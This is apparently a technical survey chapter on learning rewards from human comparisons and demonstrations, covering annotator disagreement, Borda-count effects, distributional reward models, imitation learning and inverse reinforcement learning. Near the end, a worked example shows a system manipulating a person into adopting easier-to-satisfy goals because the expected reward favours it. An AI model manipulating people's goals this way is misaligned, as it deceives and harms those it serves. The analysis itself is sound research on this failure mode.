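Consistency checks can't detect that annotators read a question differently from one another. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean emotionally supportive will each repeat their own answers next week. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If annotators have to choose between the two dates, they have to reject a defensible answer.

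Chua and colleagues let people accept as many answers as they liked. The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts with three responses each, and three participants judged the responses to each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. A reward model trained to find a single winner would treat the other accepted responses as failures.

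Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If each judgement had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, two or more responses would have reached a majority on about 80% of prompts, close to the observed 79%. So the 79% shows that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide, but it does not show that the accepted answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. The evidence for distinct viewpoints comes from the participants' written reasons, some of which described coherent local or practical considerations.

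### What pooled comparisons measure

Annotators may have stable views and read the question alike but want different things. Developers usually pool the annotators' comparisons and train the reward model without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator was following.

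Say that response A is worth 1 to two thirds of users and −10 to the other third, and that a neutral response is worth 0 to everyone. If people always choose what is better for them, A wins 67% of the comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is ln 2, or 0.69, in its favour. Yet its average value is

2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 10 = −2.67

Each person casts one vote regardless of how much they gain or lose, so the labels would be the same if the minority lost 1,000. When choices are noisy, the labels reflect the strength of people's preferences a little. With β = 1, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time because they gain so little from it, and the minority would almost never pick it. A's share would then fall to 49%, so the two responses would look about equal even though A is far worse on average.

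Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out. This saves most users a little time, but a few could miss out on aid they need to afford college.

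What the fitted reward does measure is the Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other options:

Borda(a) = average over all other options b of P(a preferred to b)

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards put the options in the same order as their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons between uniformly sampled pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any option any score. The theorem covers only the order, not the size of the gaps between rewards.

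This order can conflict with majority preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its Borda count is 70%. The Bradley–Terry fit puts B first with a reward of about 1.55, followed by A with 1.24 and C with 0. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of Borda voting, which can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Without C in the data, A would have come first, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses annotators compared.

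Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretended to like B least, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win.

None of this matters much when people's preferences differ only slightly. Except for some unusual distributions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. That condition is plausible for minor differences in taste, but not for a response that is mildly useful to most people and very harmful to some. In general, no method can recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The average may also be the wrong target. A few people with extreme preferences can dominate it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.

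### Close calls and hidden differences

Even one person's choices can mix several things. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* describes the odds of choosing A over B by

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = d + β [r(A) − r(B)]

Here the rationality parameter β can differ from pair to pair, depending on how closely the annotator looks. The default d stands for tendencies unrelated to the intended reward, such as picking the first response or the one with neater formatting.

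If annotators choose A 80% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.39. This could mean a reward gap of 1.39 with β = 1 and no default. It could also mean a gap of 6.9 that annotators barely examined (β = 0.2), or no gap and a default of 1.39. B could even be better by 1, with a default of 2.39 in favour of A. We can't distinguish these explanations by collecting more comparisons or using a larger reward model.

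An even split between annotators can mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that annotators rarely notice, such as a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie. On questions of safety, a near-even split is a reason to ask someone with more time or better tools to check the responses.

Uneven attention can also produce the wrong order even when most annotators are right about every pair. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, but they prefer A to C only 60% of the time because the difference between A and C is hard to see. A's average win rate is 60%, and B's is (40% + 88%)/2 = 64%. The fitted reward is about 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A, so B ranks above A, although A is the best response.

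The paper also looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. If each model had a single reward, the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to the log-odds for A over C. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds did not fit this pattern, compared with 2.5% expected from chance. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could cause it without a lapse of attention.

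Measuring how people reach their choices might help separate the explanations. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, response time gave a little information about how large the difference was, compared with almost none from a single choice. Judging text is messier, and response times did not improve reward models in the ResponseRank experiments described earlier.

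### Reward models that predict a spread

A reward model can give each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In the simplest version, it predicts an average μ and a standard deviation s, and the chance of preferring A to B is

Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s is meant to indicate a response that people value very differently. Another version, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call categorical, gives a probability to each of several reward levels, so it can represent a population split into two camps.

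They tested both versions on a dataset that combines two sets of labels, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. The reward models were given no information about which set a label came from. The researchers then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The "cautious" score in the table is the value that the reward has a 99% chance of exceeding.

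| Reward model | Labels used | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52% | 73% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 4% | 50% |
| Single score | Both | 25% | 68% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | Both | 32% | 66% |
| Categorical, cautious score | Both | 13% | 66% |

The spread alone did not help. Without the cautious score, the categorical model preferred the harmful response more often than the single-score model did. The cautious score also reduced the rate for the simpler version, but only from 31% to 20%. These tests measured only the reward models' preferences, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the models.

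A cautious score can protect a minority from harm, but it doesn't help a minority with a lot to gain. In the college example, the lowest scores for an answer about Pell Grants come from high-income students, who find it mildly annoying, so a cautious chatbot would still leave the grants out.

The spread also helps identify contested responses. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict about as clear a winner when annotators disagree as when they agree. Their own models, which predict a spread and learn from every annotator's label, scored 0.16 higher at telling the two situations apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

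### Anchor ratings

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* uses the two extra labels per response to fix the scale of the averages and spreads. One label records whether the response clears a low bar, and the other whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at rewards of 0 and 2. If a response clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time, its reward must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

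Among 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model was 72% accurate on the RewardBench test, and a model that predicted a spread without anchors was 73% accurate. With anchors, accuracy was 78–82%. However, the anchor ratings came from existing reward models and AI judges, not people, so some of the gain may come from information about good responses that those systems had already learned. The experiment doesn't show how well human anchor ratings would work.

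Anchors measure the intensity of a preference only within the range the bars cover. For the response that is worth 1 to most users and −10 to the rest, a low bar at −5 would show that a third of users find it very bad, but it would not distinguish a loss of 10 from a loss of 1,000. A normal distribution would also describe such a divided population poorly. Asking people how much they would pay for the better response, as Whitfill and Slocum did, measures intensity more directly.

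### Separate models for groups

If developers know who gave each label, they can train a separate reward model for each group or person. In the example with A and the neutral response, one model would score A higher and the other would score the neutral response higher. If the user's group is known, the system can then give the response that group prefers. Separate models don't determine which response to choose when everyone has to receive the same one, because the labels used to train them don't record how strongly people prefer a response.

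Finding the right groups is also difficult. In the PluriHarms data, annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%. Much of the variation lies between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain, but the result suggests that a person's age or politics is a poor substitute for their past ratings. Models personalised to individuals predicted their harm ratings better than models of the consensus did. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise recommends representing individuals and groups separately, and distinguishes systematic differences, which a model can learn, from random ones.

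Personalisation makes sense only if people have stable preferences. A model personalised to the annotator who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 would learn the noise in that person's scores.

### Better questions

Some of these problems are easier to deal with before collecting the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving annotators an "unsure" option, so that those with no view don't have to invent one, and leaving greetings and other routine exchanges out of preference data. When a response has both strengths and weaknesses, they suggest asking annotators to rate qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately, or telling them which quality matters more. Chua and colleagues collected a separate judgement of whether each answer was acceptable, which avoids a forced choice between two good answers but doesn't show which is better.

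Repeating questions can identify annotators whose answers are unstable. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000 and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They advise placing at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and including at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Showing people the same request in different words can reveal views that depend on wording, provided the two versions mean the same thing. Only three of the seven pairs in Ghafouri and colleagues' own PluriHarms analysis met that condition.

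To find out whether annotators interpret a criterion differently, the researchers suggest comparing how different groups respond to the same items and interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about what they think words such as "helpful" mean. If the interviews show two meanings, developers can ask about each one separately.

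## Learning from imperfect demonstrations

People can have a clear goal and still demonstrate it badly. Someone steering a robot arm by remote control may fumble a grasp or take a needless detour. A learner can allow for such mistakes if it has a suitable model of the demonstrator, such as noisy rationality. It still needs an estimate of the demonstrator's skill, and the demonstrations may leave out the situations that matter most.

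### How the assumed skill changes the inferred reward

Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice 100 times, taking action A 70 times and action B 30 times. Under noisy rationality,

β × [Q(A) − Q(B)] = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

As with comparisons, the record determines only this product, so the inferred advantage of A depends on the assumed β.

| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of A |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.39 |
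| 0.5 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

The record could reflect a strong preference partly hidden by carelessness (low β) or a careful person's choices between two nearly equal options (high β). A scores higher either way, so a wrong β does no harm if the system only has to pick the better action. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the noisy-rationality model is robust to any error in β, but not to errors in the discount factor or in the effects of actions. The size of A's advantage matters when choosing A carries an extra penalty, as in the heating example. If the penalty is one point, A is worth choosing if β is 0.5 but not if β is 1.

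Differences in skill between demonstrators can also distort trade-offs. Say a second person chooses C over D 95 times out of 100. If both people have a β of 1, C's advantage over D is 2.94, much larger than A's over B. If the first person has a β of 0.5 and the second a β of 2, A's advantage over B is 1.69 and C's over D is 1.47, so the choice between A and B matters more. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) therefore estimates each demonstrator's error in judging the reward.

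When the learner has seen only a few choices, β also controls how confident it becomes. Suppose it considers two equally likely possibilities, that A is better than B by 1 or that B is better than A by 1. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by the same amount. If the demonstrator's first choice is B by mistake, the odds favour B by 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, but by 20 to 1 when β is 3. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β is usually the safer error, because it makes the learner more cautious.

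### Why a flawless demonstrator can teach little

As with comparisons, error-free choices do not show how much better one option is than another. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some two-action tasks, perfect choices give no information about which of many reward functions is right, but how often a noisily rational person chooses each action identifies it exactly.

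Mistakes can be informative in longer tasks too. In one of their simulations, a car had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, which takes 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four, so the learner gained less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road when its reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the learner gained about 1 bit. The learner could use the bad driving only because its model of each driver included how far ahead that driver planned.

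In small random environments, the right amount of noise in the demonstrations gave better estimates than perfect behaviour when the record was long enough, but extreme amounts usually made the estimates worse.

Perfect demonstrations also don't show how to recover from mistakes. If a driver never drifts out of the lane, a learner that copies the driver's actions has no example of how to get back into it, but one that has inferred the driver's goal can plan a way back.

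### How copying goes wrong

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe how errors build up in behavioural cloning. A small error takes the robot somewhere the demonstrator did not go, where it has fewer examples to copy and is more likely to make another error.

Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each step and never returns. It spends an average of 0.5 steps off the path in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task, about 70 times as many. If it had learned to recover by the next step, the average for the longer task would be about 1.

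One remedy is DAgger, a method from 2011. The robot acts, and an expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. Other methods call on the expert only when the policy's uncertainty is high. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different levels of experience corrected a robot that was learning to hang mugs. Over three rounds of 25 attempts each, the cumulative share of intervention fell from 16% to 12% for one operator, from 35% to 20% for another and from 16% to 15% for the third. The operators may also have become more practised or more tolerant, so improvements in the policy may not explain the whole fall.

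A copier can also learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanies the right action. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a driving policy that can see the brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It predicts the driver's actions in recorded drives very well, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off and it does not brake. The researchers called this causal confusion and showed that giving a copier more information can make it perform worse. Inferring a reward doesn't fully prevent this, because features that always occur together, like accuracy and length in the earlier example, are just as hard to separate that way.

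Demonstrators may rely on something the robot can't see. In an industry study, *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), a robot had to choose which arm to use, but the recorded images did not show what the operators had based their choice on. The trained policy chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the demonstrations included an active search for the missing information, the policy chose correctly every time.

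An inferred goal can still apply in situations where copying the demonstration fails. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drive across a city. A learner that copies the driver learns to turn right at a particular junction, while one that infers a preference for faster roads with fewer stop signs can plan a route through streets the driver never used.

### Skill and variety in robot demonstrations

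In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies to copy human operators and measured how many demonstrations from inexperienced operators were needed to match one from an experienced operator. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a rod, the number was 1.55 when the robot had 25 seconds to finish, but only 1.11 when it had 100 seconds. Most of the difference was therefore due to slowness, which the policies had copied from the operators. In a second task, moving a can between bins, extra time reduced the number only from 1.88 to 1.61, a much smaller share of the difference.

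Inexperienced operators also took 1.93 times as long as experienced ones to record demonstrations of the nut task. They need about 1.55 × 1.93 = 3 hours to match an hour of experienced work, so under the 25-second limit, hiring them saves money only if their hourly pay is less than a third of experienced operators' pay.

Mixing demonstrations from the two groups made them less useful. If each demonstration had stayed as useful as before, a half-and-half set would have needed 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a set from experienced operators only. It needed 13% more than that. With 100 demonstrations and the longer time limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced operators' demonstrations. This is probably because the policies had to reconcile the operators' different habits. Even combining demonstrations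 from the two experienced operators gave worse results than using the same number from just one of them.

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that variety among demonstrators hinders robot learning, while variety among tasks helps. Variety in the surroundings also seems to help. A study by Lin and colleagues with over 40,000 demonstrations, reviewed in *HubEgo-100K* (2026), found that the number of different environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations.

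Policies copy some flaws in demonstrations more closely than others. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. Jerks probably vary more from one demonstration to the next, so training averages more of them out. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), two of four policies for a low-cost robot arm often failed to start moving. The recordings began with an idle period, and removing it fixed the problem for one policy.

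An operator's success rate is an imperfect guide to how useful their demonstrations are. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues had 18 novices and four experts steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. With the normal view of the hand, novices succeeded in 53% of trials and experts in 90%. Another group of novices saw the hand as a set of dots, with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 74%.

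The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy's input was a cloud of points from a depth camera, the highlighted-dots group's demonstrations gave the worst results of the three novice groups, with 46% success within 400 steps. When the input was the hand dots shown to the operators plus two dots on the mug, that group's demonstrations gave the best novice results, at 57%. With both kinds of input, the policy trained on experts' demonstrations succeeded about 13 to 16 percentage points more often than this group's. A test on a physical robot showed no clear advantage for the experts' demonstrations, but each policy had only ten trials.

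People's judgements of quality can also mislead. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes CUPID, a method that selects demonstrations by their estimated effect on the policy's success. CUPID often produced better policies than selecting the demonstrations that people considered best. In a box-tucking task, the higher-quality demonstrations taught a strategy that was brittle when the robot used it.

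These studies measured how useful demonstrations are to policies that copy actions. A learner that inferred the goal could in principle ignore slowness and detours, so Guo and colleagues' ratios do not measure how much skill matters for learning rewards.

### Learning from ranked failures

A learner can do better than its teachers if it has a ranking of their demonstrations from worst to best. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which fits a reward to pairs of ranked demonstrations using the Bradley–Terry model, then trains a policy on that reward. If a robot walks two metres in the worst attempt, four in the next and six in the best, the learned reward will probably rise with distance. Training can then produce a policy that walks ten metres, although nobody demonstrated that. Their follow-up, D-REX, did not need human rankings. It cloned a policy from the demonstrations,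 added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumed that noisier behaviour was worse.

Even very poor behaviour can be useful if it is ranked reliably. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tested a related method on random behaviour ranked by the true reward. With more than five ranked examples, the method matched or slightly outperformed a standard method given the same number of optimal demonstrations. The number of pairwise comparisons grows from one with two ranked examples to 15 with six.

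Going beyond the examples is risky because the ranking of the walks fits "further is better" and "six metres is ideal" equally well. Assuming that further is better is reasonable for walking. But if people rank drives at 30, 40 and 50 km/h from worst to best, a learned reward that keeps rising with speed could lead the system to drive at 90.

### Combining demonstrators who all fall short

Rankings are also no help when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead use a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. If the limit for demonstrator k is εₖ, the learner keeps only the reward functions r that satisfy

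(best possible return under r) − (demonstrator k's return under r) ≤ εₖ

for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

Suppose the reward for washing up is w × speed + (1 − w) × care, where w is between 0 and 1. One person is quick but careless, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for care. Another is slow but careful, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for care. A third way of washing up would score 8 on both, but nobody demonstrates it. We know that each person's reward is at most 4 points below the best possible.

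The quick person earns 10w, and the third way always earns 8. The quick person's limit therefore requires 8 − 10w ≤ 4, so w is at least 0.4. By the same reasoning, the careful person's limit means w is at most 0.6. For every weight in this range, the third way is best, though the learner never saw it demonstrated. It earns 8, while neither demonstrator earns more than 6.

A learner that assumed noisy rationality and could choose any weights for speed and care would learn badly wrong weights here. Nobody chose the third way, so the weights that best fit the choices would be negative for both qualities.

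Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the method comes close to recovering the reward functions for which the truly optimal behaviour is best. The first is that some weighted mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The remaining error is then at most the distance between the mixture's behaviour and optimal behaviour, plus the average of the demonstrators' stated shortfalls, weighted as in the mixture.

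The second condition requires no near-optimal demonstrator, but the demonstrators together must rule out every seriously wrong reward function. For each wrong function, there must be another reward function under which the optimal behaviour really is best and some demonstrator is at or near their limit. Changing from that function to the wrong one must increase the optimal behaviour's return relative to the demonstrator's. In the washing-up example, the quick person is exactly at the limit when w is 0.4. Lowering w reduces that person's return but leaves the third way's return at 8, so the limit rules out any lower weight.

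The researchers tested the second condition on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour scored below the best possible behaviour under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.39 to 0.04 as the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20. With a standard method based on noisy rationality, it only fell from 0.56 to 0.55.

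They also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made a wrong call whenever another was needed. With all five demonstrators, the learned model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

Part of this advantage may come from extra information, because the method also uses a baseline policy assumed to be much worse than the demonstrators. After applying the limits, it chooses the reward that best separates the two. The method also relies on the limits being true. In the washing-up example, limits of 7 points would leave some weights for which one of the demonstrators is already best, and limits of 2 points would leave no weights at all. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting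 with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

Even a skilled demonstrator may reveal little if the environment gives them no reason to show what they care about. In Larian and colleagues' experiments, a teacher who already knew the true reward chose informative environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a way for the learner to choose them without knowing the true reward.

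The learner first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would depend on each part of the reward. This sensitivity is similar to the Fisher information of a comparison. The learner then collects a demonstration in the environment that would reveal the most about the parts that are still uncertain.

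Villin and colleagues proved that after the first phase, the worst shortfall across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, the system may also make errors because of parts of the reward that none of the available environments could reveal.

In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was better than another. Choosing environments gave no advantage when they all revealed the same things about the reward.

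In another of their tests, inferring a reward was not always better than copying. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested the learners in 1,000 new environments. With varied training environments, the worst shortfall was 0.13 for the learner that chose among them from the start and 0.20 for the one that cycled through them. Among learners that saw only one environment, the shortfall was 0.20 for behavioural cloning and 0.24 for reward inference. The environments were small and the experts were simulated, but the result fits the earlier proofs that a reward learned in one environment can mislead in another.

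More demonstrations do not correct an expert's systematic error, just as more labels do not remove an annotator's bias. Villin and colleagues considered experts who act on a slightly wrong reward, and proved that the learned reward has two sources of error, one that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and one that is proportional to the expert's shortfall and stays the same however many there are. A wrong β has a similar effect in their setting, where the trained system also chooses noisily and the scale of the reward therefore matters. Their upper bound on the resulting shortfall grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% one.

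## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes, but people also have systematic biases. They overrate their control over chance events, give too much weight to the near future and overlook options. A learner that ignores such biases will mistake some of them for goals. However much behaviour it observes, it cannot learn both the biases and the goals without further assumptions.

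### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from biases

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. It contains all the person's skills and biases. They assume the learner already knows the person's exact policy, so it only has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

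Suppose the resident from the thermostat example turns the heater on at 67°F. The resident may have the same reward R as before, which gives 1 near 70°F and 0 elsewhere, and always pick the action with the highest return. But the resident could also have the reward −R, which gives −1 near 70°F and 0 elsewhere, and always pick the action with the lowest return. "On" then earns −1 and "off" earns 0, so this perfectly anti-rational resident also turns the heater on.

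The same trick works for any planner. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward and then applies p. The two reversals cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

For every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is therefore another that fits equally well but assumes the opposite reward. Observing the person in more environments can reduce some kinds of ambiguity about the reward, but not this one, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment. Asking the resident doesn't settle the matter either, because an answer is also behaviour. Someone who hated 70°F and always acted against their own interests would ask for 70°F.

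Every reward function fits the behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. They conclude that any policy could fall short of the best return by at least half the largest possible shortfall, depending on which reward function is correct. If the worst combination of policy and reward would lose 100 points, every policy risks losing at least 50.

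### Why preferring the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use this rule to tell R from −R.

The rule also favours some useless explanations:

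- The resident has no goals, and the planner just lists the observed actions.
- The resident wants to perform exactly the observed actions, and always does what is most rewarding at that moment.
- The resident hates performing exactly those actions, and always does what is least rewarding at that moment.

Each of these programs is only slightly longer than a description of the policy. A correct explanation must also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter than they are. A system that accepted the first explanation would have no goal. One that accepted the second would copy the resident, including the resident's mistakes, and one that accepted the third would avoid whatever the resident does.

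A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone does not determine the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture, but the reversed-sign problem does not depend on it.

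Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem.

### Assumptions and evidence that could settle it

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. One example is that people usually pick the better option when the difference is obvious, which would rule out the anti-rational resident. Noisy rationality with a positive β is a stronger assumption of this kind. Hosseini and colleagues used another when they let the majority of annotators determine the sign of the reward.

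A learner can also assume that people have a particular kind of bias and estimate how strong it is. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, and Sumeet Singh and colleagues studied people with different attitudes to risk. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases themselves from data. According to Chan and colleagues, this worked only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality. Shah's group attributed the small gain to the brittleness of their neural network.

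When a decision fits more than one goal, evidence about how the person reached it can help show which goal they had. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer who knew what its variables stood for could check whether it calculated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Finding the equivalent in a human brain would be much harder.

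The ambiguity is more dangerous when the system can influence the person. If a manipulative advertisement makes someone buy a product, they may really want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Suppose a system can score at most 50 points by serving a person's present goals. If it manipulates the person into adopting new goals that are easier to satisfy, it scores 49.8 if judged by the present goals and 100 if judged by the new ones. If it assigns a 1% probability to the new goals being the right ones, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3. This is more than 50, so the system manipulates the person.

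### How far a small modelling error spreads

Even with sensible assumptions, no model of people will be perfect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a small error in the model distorts the learned reward. In their setting, the reward depends on parameters θ, and the learner chooses the θ that makes the demonstrations most likely. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's predictions.

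Their first theorem shows that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. This holds even if each demonstrated action is the one the person is most likely to take.

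In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers have higher rewards if θ is near 0, and high numbers do if θ is near 1. Suppose the person's θ is near 0, but they feel an irrational pull towards a window a trillionth wide next to the number 1, where the probability density is a billion times what noisy rationality predicts. They pick a number in the window only about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence is about 0.01. But if the learner's only demonstration is the number 1, it infers that θ is near 1.

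Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the data. The demonstration is also unrepresentative, because although 1 is among the person's most likely choices, more than 99.9% of their choices fall outside the window.

The second theorem averages over the demonstrations that the person would actually give:

average of (distance between learned and true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

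D is the KL divergence at the true θ, averaged over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

The argument for the bound assumes plenty of data. Under the assumed model, the learned θ fits the data at least as well as the true θ. It can't fit better by more than D, because D is how far the assumed model with the true θ falls short of a perfect model. Since the curve bends at a rate of at least c, moving a distance d from its peak worsens the fit by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² is at most D, which gives the bound.

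Suppose a person has no preference between A and B but picks A 55% of the time out of habit. A learner that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, when the true gap is zero. D is about 0.005. The curve bends at the rate p(1 − p), which is also the information in a comparison. If the learner is limited to gaps where people would pick A between 10% and 90% of the time, c is 0.09 and the bound on the error is 0.33. If the range extends to gaps where people pick A 99% of the time, c falls to 0.0099 and the bound rises to 1.0, so the guarantee is weaker when the model allows for very predictable choices.

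### When the condition fails

Strong log-concavity requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it does not become more attractive again as the parameter keeps rising. This is often reasonable. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

Planning can break the condition even in a very small environment. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Its value is 9 whether θ is 1 or 9, so a small error in the model could determine which of these very different values of θ the learner picks.

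Even when the condition holds, D can be large. Hong and colleagues proved that if the person uses a discount factor γ* and the model assumes γ̃,

D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

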